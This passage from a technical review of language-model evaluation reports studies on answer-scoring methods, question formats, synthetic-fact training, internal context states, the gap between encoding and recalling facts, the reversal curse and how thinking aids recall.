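| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |

Sydney has the higher probability, but the question makes Canberra ten times as likely as before, so the ranking reverses.

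The largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% on OpenBookQA with plain probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the ratio. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the study, the ratio gave the best or joint-best result on most of the datasets.

To find out why, the researchers reversed questions about causes and effects. Originally, a model chose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as the continuation of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, they scored the same string, "the bar closed", after each of the two causes, so different wordings could no longer compete. The researchers conclude that this competition is the main reason plain probabilities do worse than the ratio.

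Their figures give this only limited support. Reversing the questions raised accuracy with plain probabilities by an average of 0.7 points across eight models, while applying the ratio to the original questions raised it by 2.9. The reversed sentences may sound less natural, which could hide part of the benefit. But the ratio probably also helps by removing the advantage that common strings have.

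The same adjustment can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question is about Australia's largest city, and the model gives Sydney 0.60 and Canberra 0.10. With the lead-in values from the table, Sydney's ratio is 3 and Canberra's is 5, so the tester would record the wrong city. More generally, Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the ratio penalises answers that are right for many questions. They also found that the ratio always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models they tested.

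The ratio also does badly on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2% with length normalisation and 53.5% with the ratio. Many wrong endings are strange even out of context, and dividing by an ending's ordinary probability removes that clue. Across the 15 models in the OLMES study, the ratio scored 54.1% on OpenBookQA, compared with 42.5% for normalisation by characters. On PIQA, a test of practical know-how, the ratio scored 64.1% and normalisation by characters scored 77.6%. OLMES therefore sets one correction for each benchmark and applies it to every model.

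### Which benchmarks favour which format

Lee and colleagues compared the two formats on eight benchmarks, using 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families with up to 24 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Benchmark | Chance | Letter format | Answer scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 |
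| MMLU | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

They attribute the pattern to the tasks. Many questions in the first five benchmarks require comparing the options, as in "Which of the following …?". The last three involve completing a text, which is close to what models do in pretraining.

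But some of the gap comes from the set-up. On MMLU and the other question benchmarks, the letter prompt ended in "Answer:", while the answer-scoring prompt was the bare question. The researchers also normalised by tokens throughout. On OpenBookQA, that method averaged 44.2% in the OLMES study, ten points lower than the ratio, so the choice of correction may explain part of the 30-point gap on that benchmark.

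Scores also depended on whether the prompt included a worked example. When choosing a letter, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.2% on HellaSwag without an example and 84.5% with one, compared with 76.4% under answer scoring. One example is unlikely to teach a model which endings are plausible for thousands of other passages, so the model could already pick them out, but it did not do so in the letter format until it was shown how the format worked. On CommonsenseQA, the example raised the answer-scoring result instead, from 31.1% to 70.8%.

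With ten examples, eight models did better on HellaSwag by letter than by answer scoring, up from one without examples. Llama-3.2-1B, however, was still at chance by letter. Whether answer scoring works better on this benchmark therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the task.

### Picking a format for each question

Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question, and compared the results with those from using the single format that did better on the whole benchmark.

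In one version, the classifier learned from hand-written rules. For example, the rules assigned "which" questions to the letter format and unfinished sentences to answer scoring. Accuracy fell on nearly every benchmark, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA and 8 on MMLU. The drop on OpenBookQA was probably so large because many of its questions are unfinished sentences, which the rules assign to answer scoring even though the models do much better with letters.

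In the other version, the classifier learned from the models' own results on separate training questions. Each question's label was the format in which the model had answered correctly or, if it had done so in both, the one in which it was clearly more confident. This raised average accuracy by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on MMLU and changed by less than one point on the other benchmarks. Lee and colleagues conclude that testing every question in the same format can underestimate what models can do.

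But choosing between two attempts can raise a score without revealing any ability. If a model guesses at random twice on each two-option question and the tester keeps the right guess whenever there is one, the model will score 75% on average. The gain is evidence of ability only if the tester chooses without using the right answer.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B on PIQA suggest that it did. This model scored 49.1% by letter, which is chance, and 76.7% with answer scoring. With the classifier it reached 88.4%. Adding guesses to a better method can help only if something identifies the lucky ones. Suppose the model picks the same letter almost every time. A classifier that knows where the right answer stands could choose the letter format whenever that letter is correct, and answer scoring otherwise. The expected accuracy would be:

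0.491 + 0.509 × 0.767 = 0.881

This is very close to the reported figure. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If that means the position of the correct answer, the answer key leaked into the choice of format, even though the training labels came from other questions. The description is too brief to tell. The classifier may also have learned to solve PIQA questions itself, since it trained on thousands of them. In that case, the higher score would partly measure the classifier's ability instead of the language model's.

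The average gain was 0.07 points on SocialIQA, a benchmark about social situations that was not in the classifier's training data. Running the classifier again without the answer index would show how much of the improvement on the other benchmarks depends on the index.

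## How the form of the training text decides which prompts work

Nobody can say which sentences about Paris were in a public language model's training text. If the model correctly answers "What is the capital of France?", it may have learned the fact from an encyclopedia article, or its training text may have contained that question with the answer. To remove this uncertainty, researchers invent people and countries, write texts about them and train a model on those texts. They then know every wording of each fact in the training text and can test the model with a new one.

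A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact under conditions close to those in which it learned it, for example by finishing a sentence from its training text. It recalls an encoded fact when it produces that fact in answer to a request worded differently from the training text.

### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A biography gives these details in six sentences and mentions the full name only in the first. In two-stage training, the researchers trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. In mixed training, the model gets the biographies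 and the questions about half the people together from the start.

| Biographies per person | Training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | Two-stage | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | Two-stage | 4.4% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | Two-stage | 70% |
| Five, different wording in the same order | Two-stage | 41% |
| Five, different wording and order | Two-stage | 96.6% |
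| One, fixed order | Mixed | 86.6% |

The model in the first row had encoded the facts, since it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when continuing a biography. It also learned to answer the training questions almost perfectly, but not questions about people who appeared only in the biographies. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

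More than half of the correct answers in the first row concerned birth dates, which every biography gives right after the name. The employer comes in the fifth sentence, by which point the model can identify the person from the birth date, city, university and major, without connecting the employer to the name. A question gives the name without the other details the model relied on. Classifiers trained on the model's activations support this explanation. When the model was trained on single biographies, they could hardly predict the employer until just before the biography stated it, but when it was trained on varied and reordered ones, they could predict it right after the name.

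The figures in the table are also consistent with this explanation. Training on the same sentences in five different orders helped more than training on five wordings in the same order, even though only the rewording varied the sentences themselves. Reordering prevents the model from relying on what usually comes before a detail.

The same dependence can occur within a single answer. In another paper from the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a model could correctly give a person's full birth date but struggled when asked for the year alone, even after training on such questions. In the biographies, the year always follows the month and day, and the model apparently had to write those first.

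Only some people need several biographies for the model to answer most questions about the others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they compare to celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They left the original people's biographies unchanged and included training questions only about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the improvement came from similar texts about other people and not from better English.

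### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can still sometimes recall a fact it has learned in only one wording. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts in which a meaningless token stood for the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stands for "mother". Training covered 100 facts for each of five relations and repeated them 20 times.

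The model then produced the right name 36% of the time when given ordinary prompts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The researchers trained it again on half the facts, using one ordinary wording for each relation, and accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76%. For the relation between a book and its author, repeated training on just one fact in one wording brought accuracy on new wordings to about 75%. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens.

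Two differences from the biography experiments may explain why this worked. Qwen had already been trained on a great deal of English, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained on almost nothing but biographies. The rote sentences also placed the name directly before the token for the relation, so the model could not rely on other details about the person. When Wu and colleagues left out that token and trained on bare pairs of names, the later training did not produce the same general recall.

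A theoretical paper, *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), derives conditions under which training on questions also makes other facts retrievable. The questions need not include every fact, but they must cover enough of the wordings through which the model encoded its facts. Let K be the number of wordings the model saw for each fact, N the number of facts in the question training, and R the number of possible wordings. Facts can remain inaccessible if

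N × K is no larger than the order of R

The product is an upper limit on how many wordings the training can cover, because different facts may share them.

This condition can't explain the 9.7%, because the question training covered 50,000 people with only about 50 sentence templates for each detail, so every template came up many times. In the theoretical model, attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text) learns to suppress irrelevant context. The model trained on single biographies evidently had not learned to ignore the earlier sentences.

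### Why mixing questions with statements helps

Mixed training reached 86.6% with just one biography per person. But 80% of the training entries were questions, far more than in ordinary training text. The model also learned in an unusual order, first learning the answers for the half of the people whose questions it saw and only later connecting those answers with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

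In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 invented people and trained the models on questions about half of them. On questions about the other half, mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than two-stage training, although models trained either way had encoded the biographies.

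Training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model to better predict the current text. For each person, the researchers compared the gradient from a biography sentence with the gradient from the matching question. For people the mixed model later answered questions about correctly, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training, with a similarity of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged while the model learned the biographies. Their similarity rose when the questions began but stayed below 0.7.

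Because the gradients agree, the two formats come to produce similar internal states, the vectors the model uses to compute its answer. For 76% of people in the mixed Llama model, the biography and question states for their occupation were similar enough that recall usually succeeded. In the two-stage model, this was true for only 20%. The agreement was concentrated in a small set of parameters that both formats had changed substantially, and this set was larger after mixed training than after two-stage training.

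A question can retrieve a fact that the model has seen only in a statement, perhaps because the question leads to almost the same internal state as the statement did, and the model has already learned what comes next from there. The mixed model also relied less on the rest of the biography than the two-stage model did. For occupations, the name and the phrase introducing the occupation gave the mixed model 81.6% of the accuracy it got from the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% for the two-stage model.

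The evidence for this account has two weaknesses. The researchers measured similarity in a part of the internal state they chose partly because it differed more when recall failed than when it succeeded, so some of the separation between successes and failures is built into the measure. They also did not change the gradients or states during training to test whether recall would change too.

### Learning the request before the fact

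In mixed training, a model learns facts and how to answer questions at the same time, so the two are hard to separate. An earlier study, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024), found that training a model on questions about related topics before training it on new documents helped it answer questions about those documents. The same kind of question training afterwards was ineffective.

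Jang and colleagues, whose work on the last words of a prompt came up earlier, built an experiment around this order. Their main model was Pythia-410M, a pretrained base model. The first training stage used 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy of the model saw these facts only as statements. Another copy saw them in five forms:

- a statement, "The capital of A is B."
- a label, "Capital of A: B."
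- a question with an answer cue, "Q: What is the capital of A? A: B."
- a short dialogue in which a user asks for the capital and an assistant names it
- an order, "Name the capital of A: B."

In the second stage, the researchers trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y," and then tested 300 of the new facts. Any difference between the copies had to come from the first stage, which didn't include these countries. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over eight training runs.

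| Test prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

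The first row shows that both copies encoded the new facts equally well. In the last row, the copy trained on statements never produced the right capital, while the other nearly always did. (The 0.2% reported earlier for the same list form came from a run that taught five kinds of facts together.) Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its accuracy on the list form at zero, so weak learning of the facts doesn't explain the failure.

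The second copy had learned to answer after certain kinds of endings, not after every possible request for a capital. Its first stage included "Capital of A:", which differs from the list form only by the dash. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any of the five forms, and accuracy on them improved much less.

Jang and colleagues next tested whether the first stage needed to contain true or relevant information. In the first stage, they paired each country with another country's capital, using only the label form, and then taught the new capitals as before. Accuracy on the list form was still 63.9%. When the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals, accuracy was 90.0%. These two versions used different amounts of text and fewer forms than the original, so the gap between their scores means little. Neither first stage could have taught the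 model the new capitals, or even correct facts of the same kind, so the model must have learned something about responding to the request itself.

In another version, the first stage again used only statements, and a fraction of the new facts appeared in the five forms during the second stage. The researchers tested only facts that had appeared as statements. Putting just 5% of the facts in the five forms raised accuracy on the list form from zero to 38.1%, and putting 20% in those forms raised it to 74.4%. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements gave an accuracy of only 0.3%.

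This is compatible with the very large gains Allen-Zhu and Li got from varied statements, because their models also went through a second stage of training on questions. Varied biographies let the model find each detail from the name, and the questions taught it how to respond to a request. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the name was always available in the short training sentence, but the model lacked experience with the request.

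*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar transfer in a larger model, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on rewritten versions of fictional stories. Replacing half of this text with questions and answers about unrelated medical records improved the model's results on questions about the stories. Using questions and answers about the stories improved results more, since these also taught facts about the stories. The model had to give a short explanation before each multiple-choice answer, so the medical questions may have improved its reasoning as well as its recall.

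### The state just before the answer

A model predicts the next token from its vector at the prompt's last token. Jang and colleagues call this vector the context state, and they tested its role by swapping it between prompts.

The copy trained only on statements had an accuracy of 0.0% on the list prompt. Accuracy rose to 96.3% when the state at the prompt's final colon was replaced, partway through the computation, with the same model's state at the end of "The capital of X is". The opposite swap, from the list prompt into the statement, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Substituting a random vector of the same size did not raise accuracy on the list prompt, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

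When the replacement state came from a prompt about a different country, the model still gave the capital of the country in the list prompt in 95.1% of cases. This rules out the possibility that the replacement state simply carried the right capital with it. States from prompts about currencies and populations worked almost as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%.

Part of the effect comes from the word "is" itself. A swap before the first layer is the same as replacing the colon with "is", which on its own raises accuracy to 94.8%. At layer 4, a state taken from the end of "The weather today is" restored 73.4%, so most of the benefit there still came from that word. At layer 6, the same state restored only about 2%, while states from prompts that named some country still restored at least 70%, so a state had to reflect more than the last word to have much effect.

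Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, followed what happens at this position through the remaining layers. The study used four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and short fill-in-the-blank prompts, some about facts and others about things like plurals and opposites. Suppose the model is completing a prompt for the capital of France, and the experimenter replaces its final state with one from a prompt for the language of Japan. There are three telling outcomes:

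- "Paris" means that the original request still controls the answer.
- "French" means that the swap has changed the relation but not the country.
- "Japanese" means that it has changed both.

A successful swap typically produced "French" in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late layers. Agarwal also varied the relation and the country separately. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, swapping the state began to change the relation reliably at layer 10 and the country at layer 20. The relation changed first in all four models, and the gap between the two was 31% to 44% of the network's depth.

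At first, the model has information about the country at the country's own token but not at the final token. When Agarwal swapped the state at the country's token in the early and middle layers, the answer changed to match in 90% to 100% of cases. The same swap at the final token had almost no effect in the early layers. The model therefore identifies the kind of fact needed before it uses the particular country.

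This probably explains why a hidden state from a prompt about another country worked for Jang and colleagues. They swapped states in the first few of the model's 24 layers, where the final position would already reflect the request but not yet the country. Agarwal didn't test question prompts, so it is not known whether the same sequence occurs after a question mark or "A:".

### Changing the state only during learning

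The swaps affect facts the model has already encoded. Jang and colleagues also asked whether the state at the moment of learning determines which prompts will work later. Zhang and colleagues' study did not include this kind of intervention.

They repeated the second training stage with the same sentences, "The capital of X is Y." While the model processed each sentence, they added a vector to its state just before the capital, which moved the state towards those that a list, a label or a question would normally produce. They had calculated the vectors from the first-stage countries, so the new countries never appeared in any of these forms. After training, they stopped adding vectors and tested the model with "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate them.

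| Model and facts | No change | Random change | Change towards other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

Accuracy on the trained statement stayed at 99% or higher throughout. The text was identical in all three conditions, so the improvement can't come from extra wordings. This is strong evidence that a model partly ties a fact to the internal state it was in when it learned the fact.

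The random changes raised Qwen's accuracy by 24 points, although they contained nothing about other request forms. Variation in the state may therefore help by itself, perhaps because the model can no longer depend on one exact state, much as reordering the biographies kept it from depending on one exact sequence of sentences. The direction of the change also matters, since the targeted change helped far more than the random ones in the two Pythia models.

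### Larger models and other training methods

Whether a model fails completely on the list form depends on what it learned before the experiment. After a first stage of training on statements only, Pythia-1.4B scored 4.0% on the list form and Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Qwen and Pythia-1.4B are almost the same size. Qwen had probably seen more text in which an answer follows a colon. Swapping states also affected Qwen less. When the list prompt's state replaced the statement's, Qwen still named 55.0% of the capitals, compared with 2.3% for Pythia-410M.

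The training was also unusually narrow, with each new fact appearing about eleven times, always in the same sentence. Jang and colleagues point out that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that larger or instruction-tuned models may respond differently. The zeros in the table therefore don't indicate how often a current chat model fails to recall a fact it has encoded.

The gap between completing a statement and answering a question does appear with a different training method. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, left GPT-2 unchanged and wrote 50 invented facts into added memory modules. The model completed all 50 training sentences correctly. When they asked it questions about the same facts, its output contained the right answer in 5% to 29% of cases, depending on which parts of the modules they had trained. Even these figures may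 overstate recall, because many facts shared an answer and the right words could appear by chance. GPT-2 is also poor at answering questions generally, so part of the gap is unrelated to the new facts.

The number of facts also matters. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), as the number of facts grew, errors on reworded questions began to rise before errors on the direct form did. A model that recalls 20 invented facts in any wording may not do so with thousands.

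In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned the largest models in this group of studies, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, on facts about real and invented subjects. After they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events from 2024, which its earlier training could not have covered, it answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. This shows that larger models can also fail to answer questions about facts stated in their training text.

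Zhao and colleagues then varied the training text and the test separately. They presented facts as articles, questions and answers, conversations or reasoning problems, with about the same amount of text per fact. They used six kinds of test. Accuracy was generally higher when the test resembled the training text, as the experiments with smaller models would suggest.

Articles were an exception. Models trained on questions and answers completed Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles, even though the test matched the articles' format. Models trained on articles did particularly poorly on direct questions. Zhao and colleagues have no simple explanation for this. The reason may be that a question and its answer put the subject, the relation and the fact close together, while an article spreads them among many other details, as the fixed biographies did. If so, the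 training format affects how well the model connects a fact with its subject, as well as which requests it learns to answer.

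## Stored facts and retrievable facts

In experiments with invented facts, researchers can control the training text, but they can't do this with commercial models. Calderon and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, because it was very probably part of every large model's training text. If a model can finish a Wikipedia passage but can't answer a question about the same fact, it has probably stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

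### Encoded facts and known facts

Each fact in this test links two things mentioned in a Wikipedia passage. A direct question asks for the one that comes later, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The table shows the six prompts adapted to this fact.

| Prompt | Text | Answer | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
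| Passage completion | The passage, cut off after "played their first gig at the" | The Boardwalk | Encoding |
| Contextual question | The passage without its last sentence, then "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | The Boardwalk | Encoding |
| Direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk | Knowing |
| Direct question, reworded | What club was the first Oasis show at? | The Boardwalk | Knowing |
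| Reverse question | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis | Knowing |
| Reverse question, reworded | What well-known band did its first show at the Boardwalk? | Oasis | Knowing |

The model answers each prompt eight times, and a grading model marks the answers. The grade of a prompt q is the share of correct answers:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Partly correct answers and refusals don't count toward a prompt's grade, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four refusals give a grade of 0.75. A prompt succeeds if its grade is above 0.5.

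A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of the two passage prompts, and as known if it succeeds on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the rule for knowledge stricter. They argue that one success in the original passage is enough to show that the model has stored the fact, whereas knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question.

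They ask the four questions both with and without thinking, which here means intermediate text that the model writes before it answers. The passage prompts never allow thinking, because the model might then work out the answer instead of reproducing it. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model can't finish the Oasis passage and can't answer all four questions.
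- Recall failure: it finishes the passage but fails at least one question, even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it finishes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
- Direct recall: it finishes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it can't finish the passage but answers all four questions with thinking, perhaps by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there.

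### What the models could and could not recall

The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
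| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not directly recall 26% to 34% of the facts despite having encoded them, but thinking reduced this share to 11% to 12%. These percentages may not hold for the best models released since. Within the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts, but that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

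Rare facts were harder to recall. The researchers compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

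Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%.

The researchers found no significant effect of rewording in any of 104 tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered every model, with and without thinking, and four pairs of wordings, two of them multiple-choice. By contrast, in the small models that Jang and colleagues trained, one word at the end of a prompt could determine the outcome. But the 104 tests only compared complete questions with each other, so they don't show whether replacing a question with an unfinished statement would matter. They also compared overall success rates, so they wouldn't detect a case where two wordings each succeeded on 80% of the facts but not on the same 80%.

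### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

Requiring one success out of two for encoding and four out of four for knowing creates a gap by itself. As an illustration, suppose that every prompt succeeds 93% of the time, independently of the others. Then the two rules give:

- encoded: 1 − 0.07² = 99.5%
- known: 0.93⁴ = 74.8%

The hypothetical model appears unable to retrieve a quarter of the facts it stored, even though the questions are no harder for it than the passages. Real prompts about the same fact are not independent, since a model that fails one wording will often fail the other. But the example is close enough to the results for Gemini-3-Pro to be a concern.

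The rule can also exaggerate the effect of rarity. If each prompt succeeded on 96% of popular facts and 89% of rare ones, again independently, direct recall would be 85% and 63%, almost exactly the observed rates, while encoding would differ by only one point. A 7-point difference on every prompt would therefore look like a problem almost entirely with recall rather than storage.

GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to answer all four questions correctly. When only the two direct questions counted, the figure was 82.9%. So about half of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from requiring the reverse questions too.

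These figures also put bounds on how often GPT-5 fails a single question. It succeeds on both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts, so it fails at least one for 17.1%. Its average failure rate on a single direct question is therefore between 8.5%, if it never fails both, and 17.1%, if it fails both whenever it fails one. For reverse questions, the same reasoning gives 13% to 26%. Across all four questions, GPT-5 fails a single question about an encoded fact between 11% and 22% of the time, compared with 35% under the strict rule.

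That is still a substantial failure rate, and the encoding results don't seem to depend on luck. When the researchers raised the threshold for success from 0.5 to 0.99, which required practically every gradable answer to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The recall problem is real, though the scoring rule makes it look larger than it is.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

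The passages have a median length of 100 words, so a model might infer the missing name from the text without having learned the fact. The test would then wrongly count the fact as encoded.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They instructed a language model to reject answers that a reader could guess, such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Further checks removed answers that general knowledge would supply and passages with several plausible endings. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed.

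Two of these aims conflict, however. A passage must allow only one answer, but the more it narrows the possibilities, the easier the answer is to infer. One passage given as a suitable example in the instructions describes the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". Anyone who knows that the modern Games began in Athens could complete it without having read about the stadium. The filter also used a language model to judge what is guessable, and that judgment is weaker evidence than a test on passages that the models can't have seen.

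Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the passages. But a much larger model has stored more about the surrounding subject and can infer more from the same text. The 95% to 98% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the strongest models have stored.

The questions can also give away answers. To make a reverse question unambiguous, the researchers sometimes added a detail, as in "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" A model that knows which film Cortellesi directed can answer this without knowing where it premiered.

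### The reversal curse

A language model that learns a fact in one direction often can't give it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. Left-to-right training seems to be the cause. A model trained on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" learns to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but that sentence doesn't train it to predict "Oasis" after "Boardwalk".

Descriptions of the reversal curse often use the shorthand that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this is misleading, because swapping two names doesn't always produce a valid statement. For example, the correct reversal of "A is the mother of B" is "B is the child of A". A fair test has to use the inverse relation, and the original fact has to support the answer.

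A model could also fail in this way because it doesn't understand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this explanation separately from the effect of word order in controlled experiments and found that word order was responsible. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. This may be why GPT-5 does well on most reverse questions about Wikipedia facts, since the web is likely to state many of them in both orders.

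Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a problem of recall and that models store the connection in both directions. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the models only had to pick the right answer from four options. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

But a multiple-choice question lists "Oasis" among the options, so the model can start from Oasis and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could then answer correctly using only the forward connection.

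*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a text and having the model restore them. The models answered reverse questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the name being asked for. Inside the models, the two directions looked more like separate entries than one fact that could be read either way. A model that fails a reverse question may therefore never have stored the fact in that direction, in which case it is misleading to call the error a recall failure.

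### How thinking helps a model recall

Thinking narrowed both gaps. Gemini-3-Pro's recall improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. GPT-5's 9-point gap between direct and reverse questions shrank to 2 points. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded.

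More varied answers could explain some of this, because a model that tries different answers will sometimes hit the right one. Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main cause for models trained to think, because those models' answers became more consistently correct. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only instructed to think step by step. They more often gave at least one correct answer out of eight, but less often got nearly all eight right.

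Inference is harder to exclude. The researchers point out that saying where Oasis first played doesn't require a long chain of reasoning, and that thinking helps mostly with encoded facts. But a model that has encoded a fact probably also knows more about the subject, so inference should also succeed more often for encoded facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let a tester turn thinking on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate for every model on both question sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions labelled as complex did not gain noticeably more than simple ones, so breaking a question into steps is unlikely to be the main reason thinking helps.

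One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated one, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation even when they contain no information. On the first set, however, accuracy fell when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

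The rest of the improvement seems to come from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed statements that linked an answer to the question, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. In the Oasis case, recalling the band's early days in Manchester could similarly help the model produce the Boardwalk. However, models that invented facts while thinking were more likely to give a wrong final answer.

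A model that thinks before answering doesn't automatically recall all it can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models with and without an instruction to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It concludes that the models don't reason as well as they could about recall questions by default, but that further training can improve this reasoning.

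More thinking may not help with every kind of fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked newer models, including GPT 5.4, for old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to how often the models gave the right value. This doesn't directly contradict the other results, because those compare thinking with no thinking, while this study compares different amounts of thinking. The material may matter too. A band's history contains many related facts that can lead to the name of a club, but little in the account of a basketball game leads to its exact score.

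### Correct answers that a model never gives

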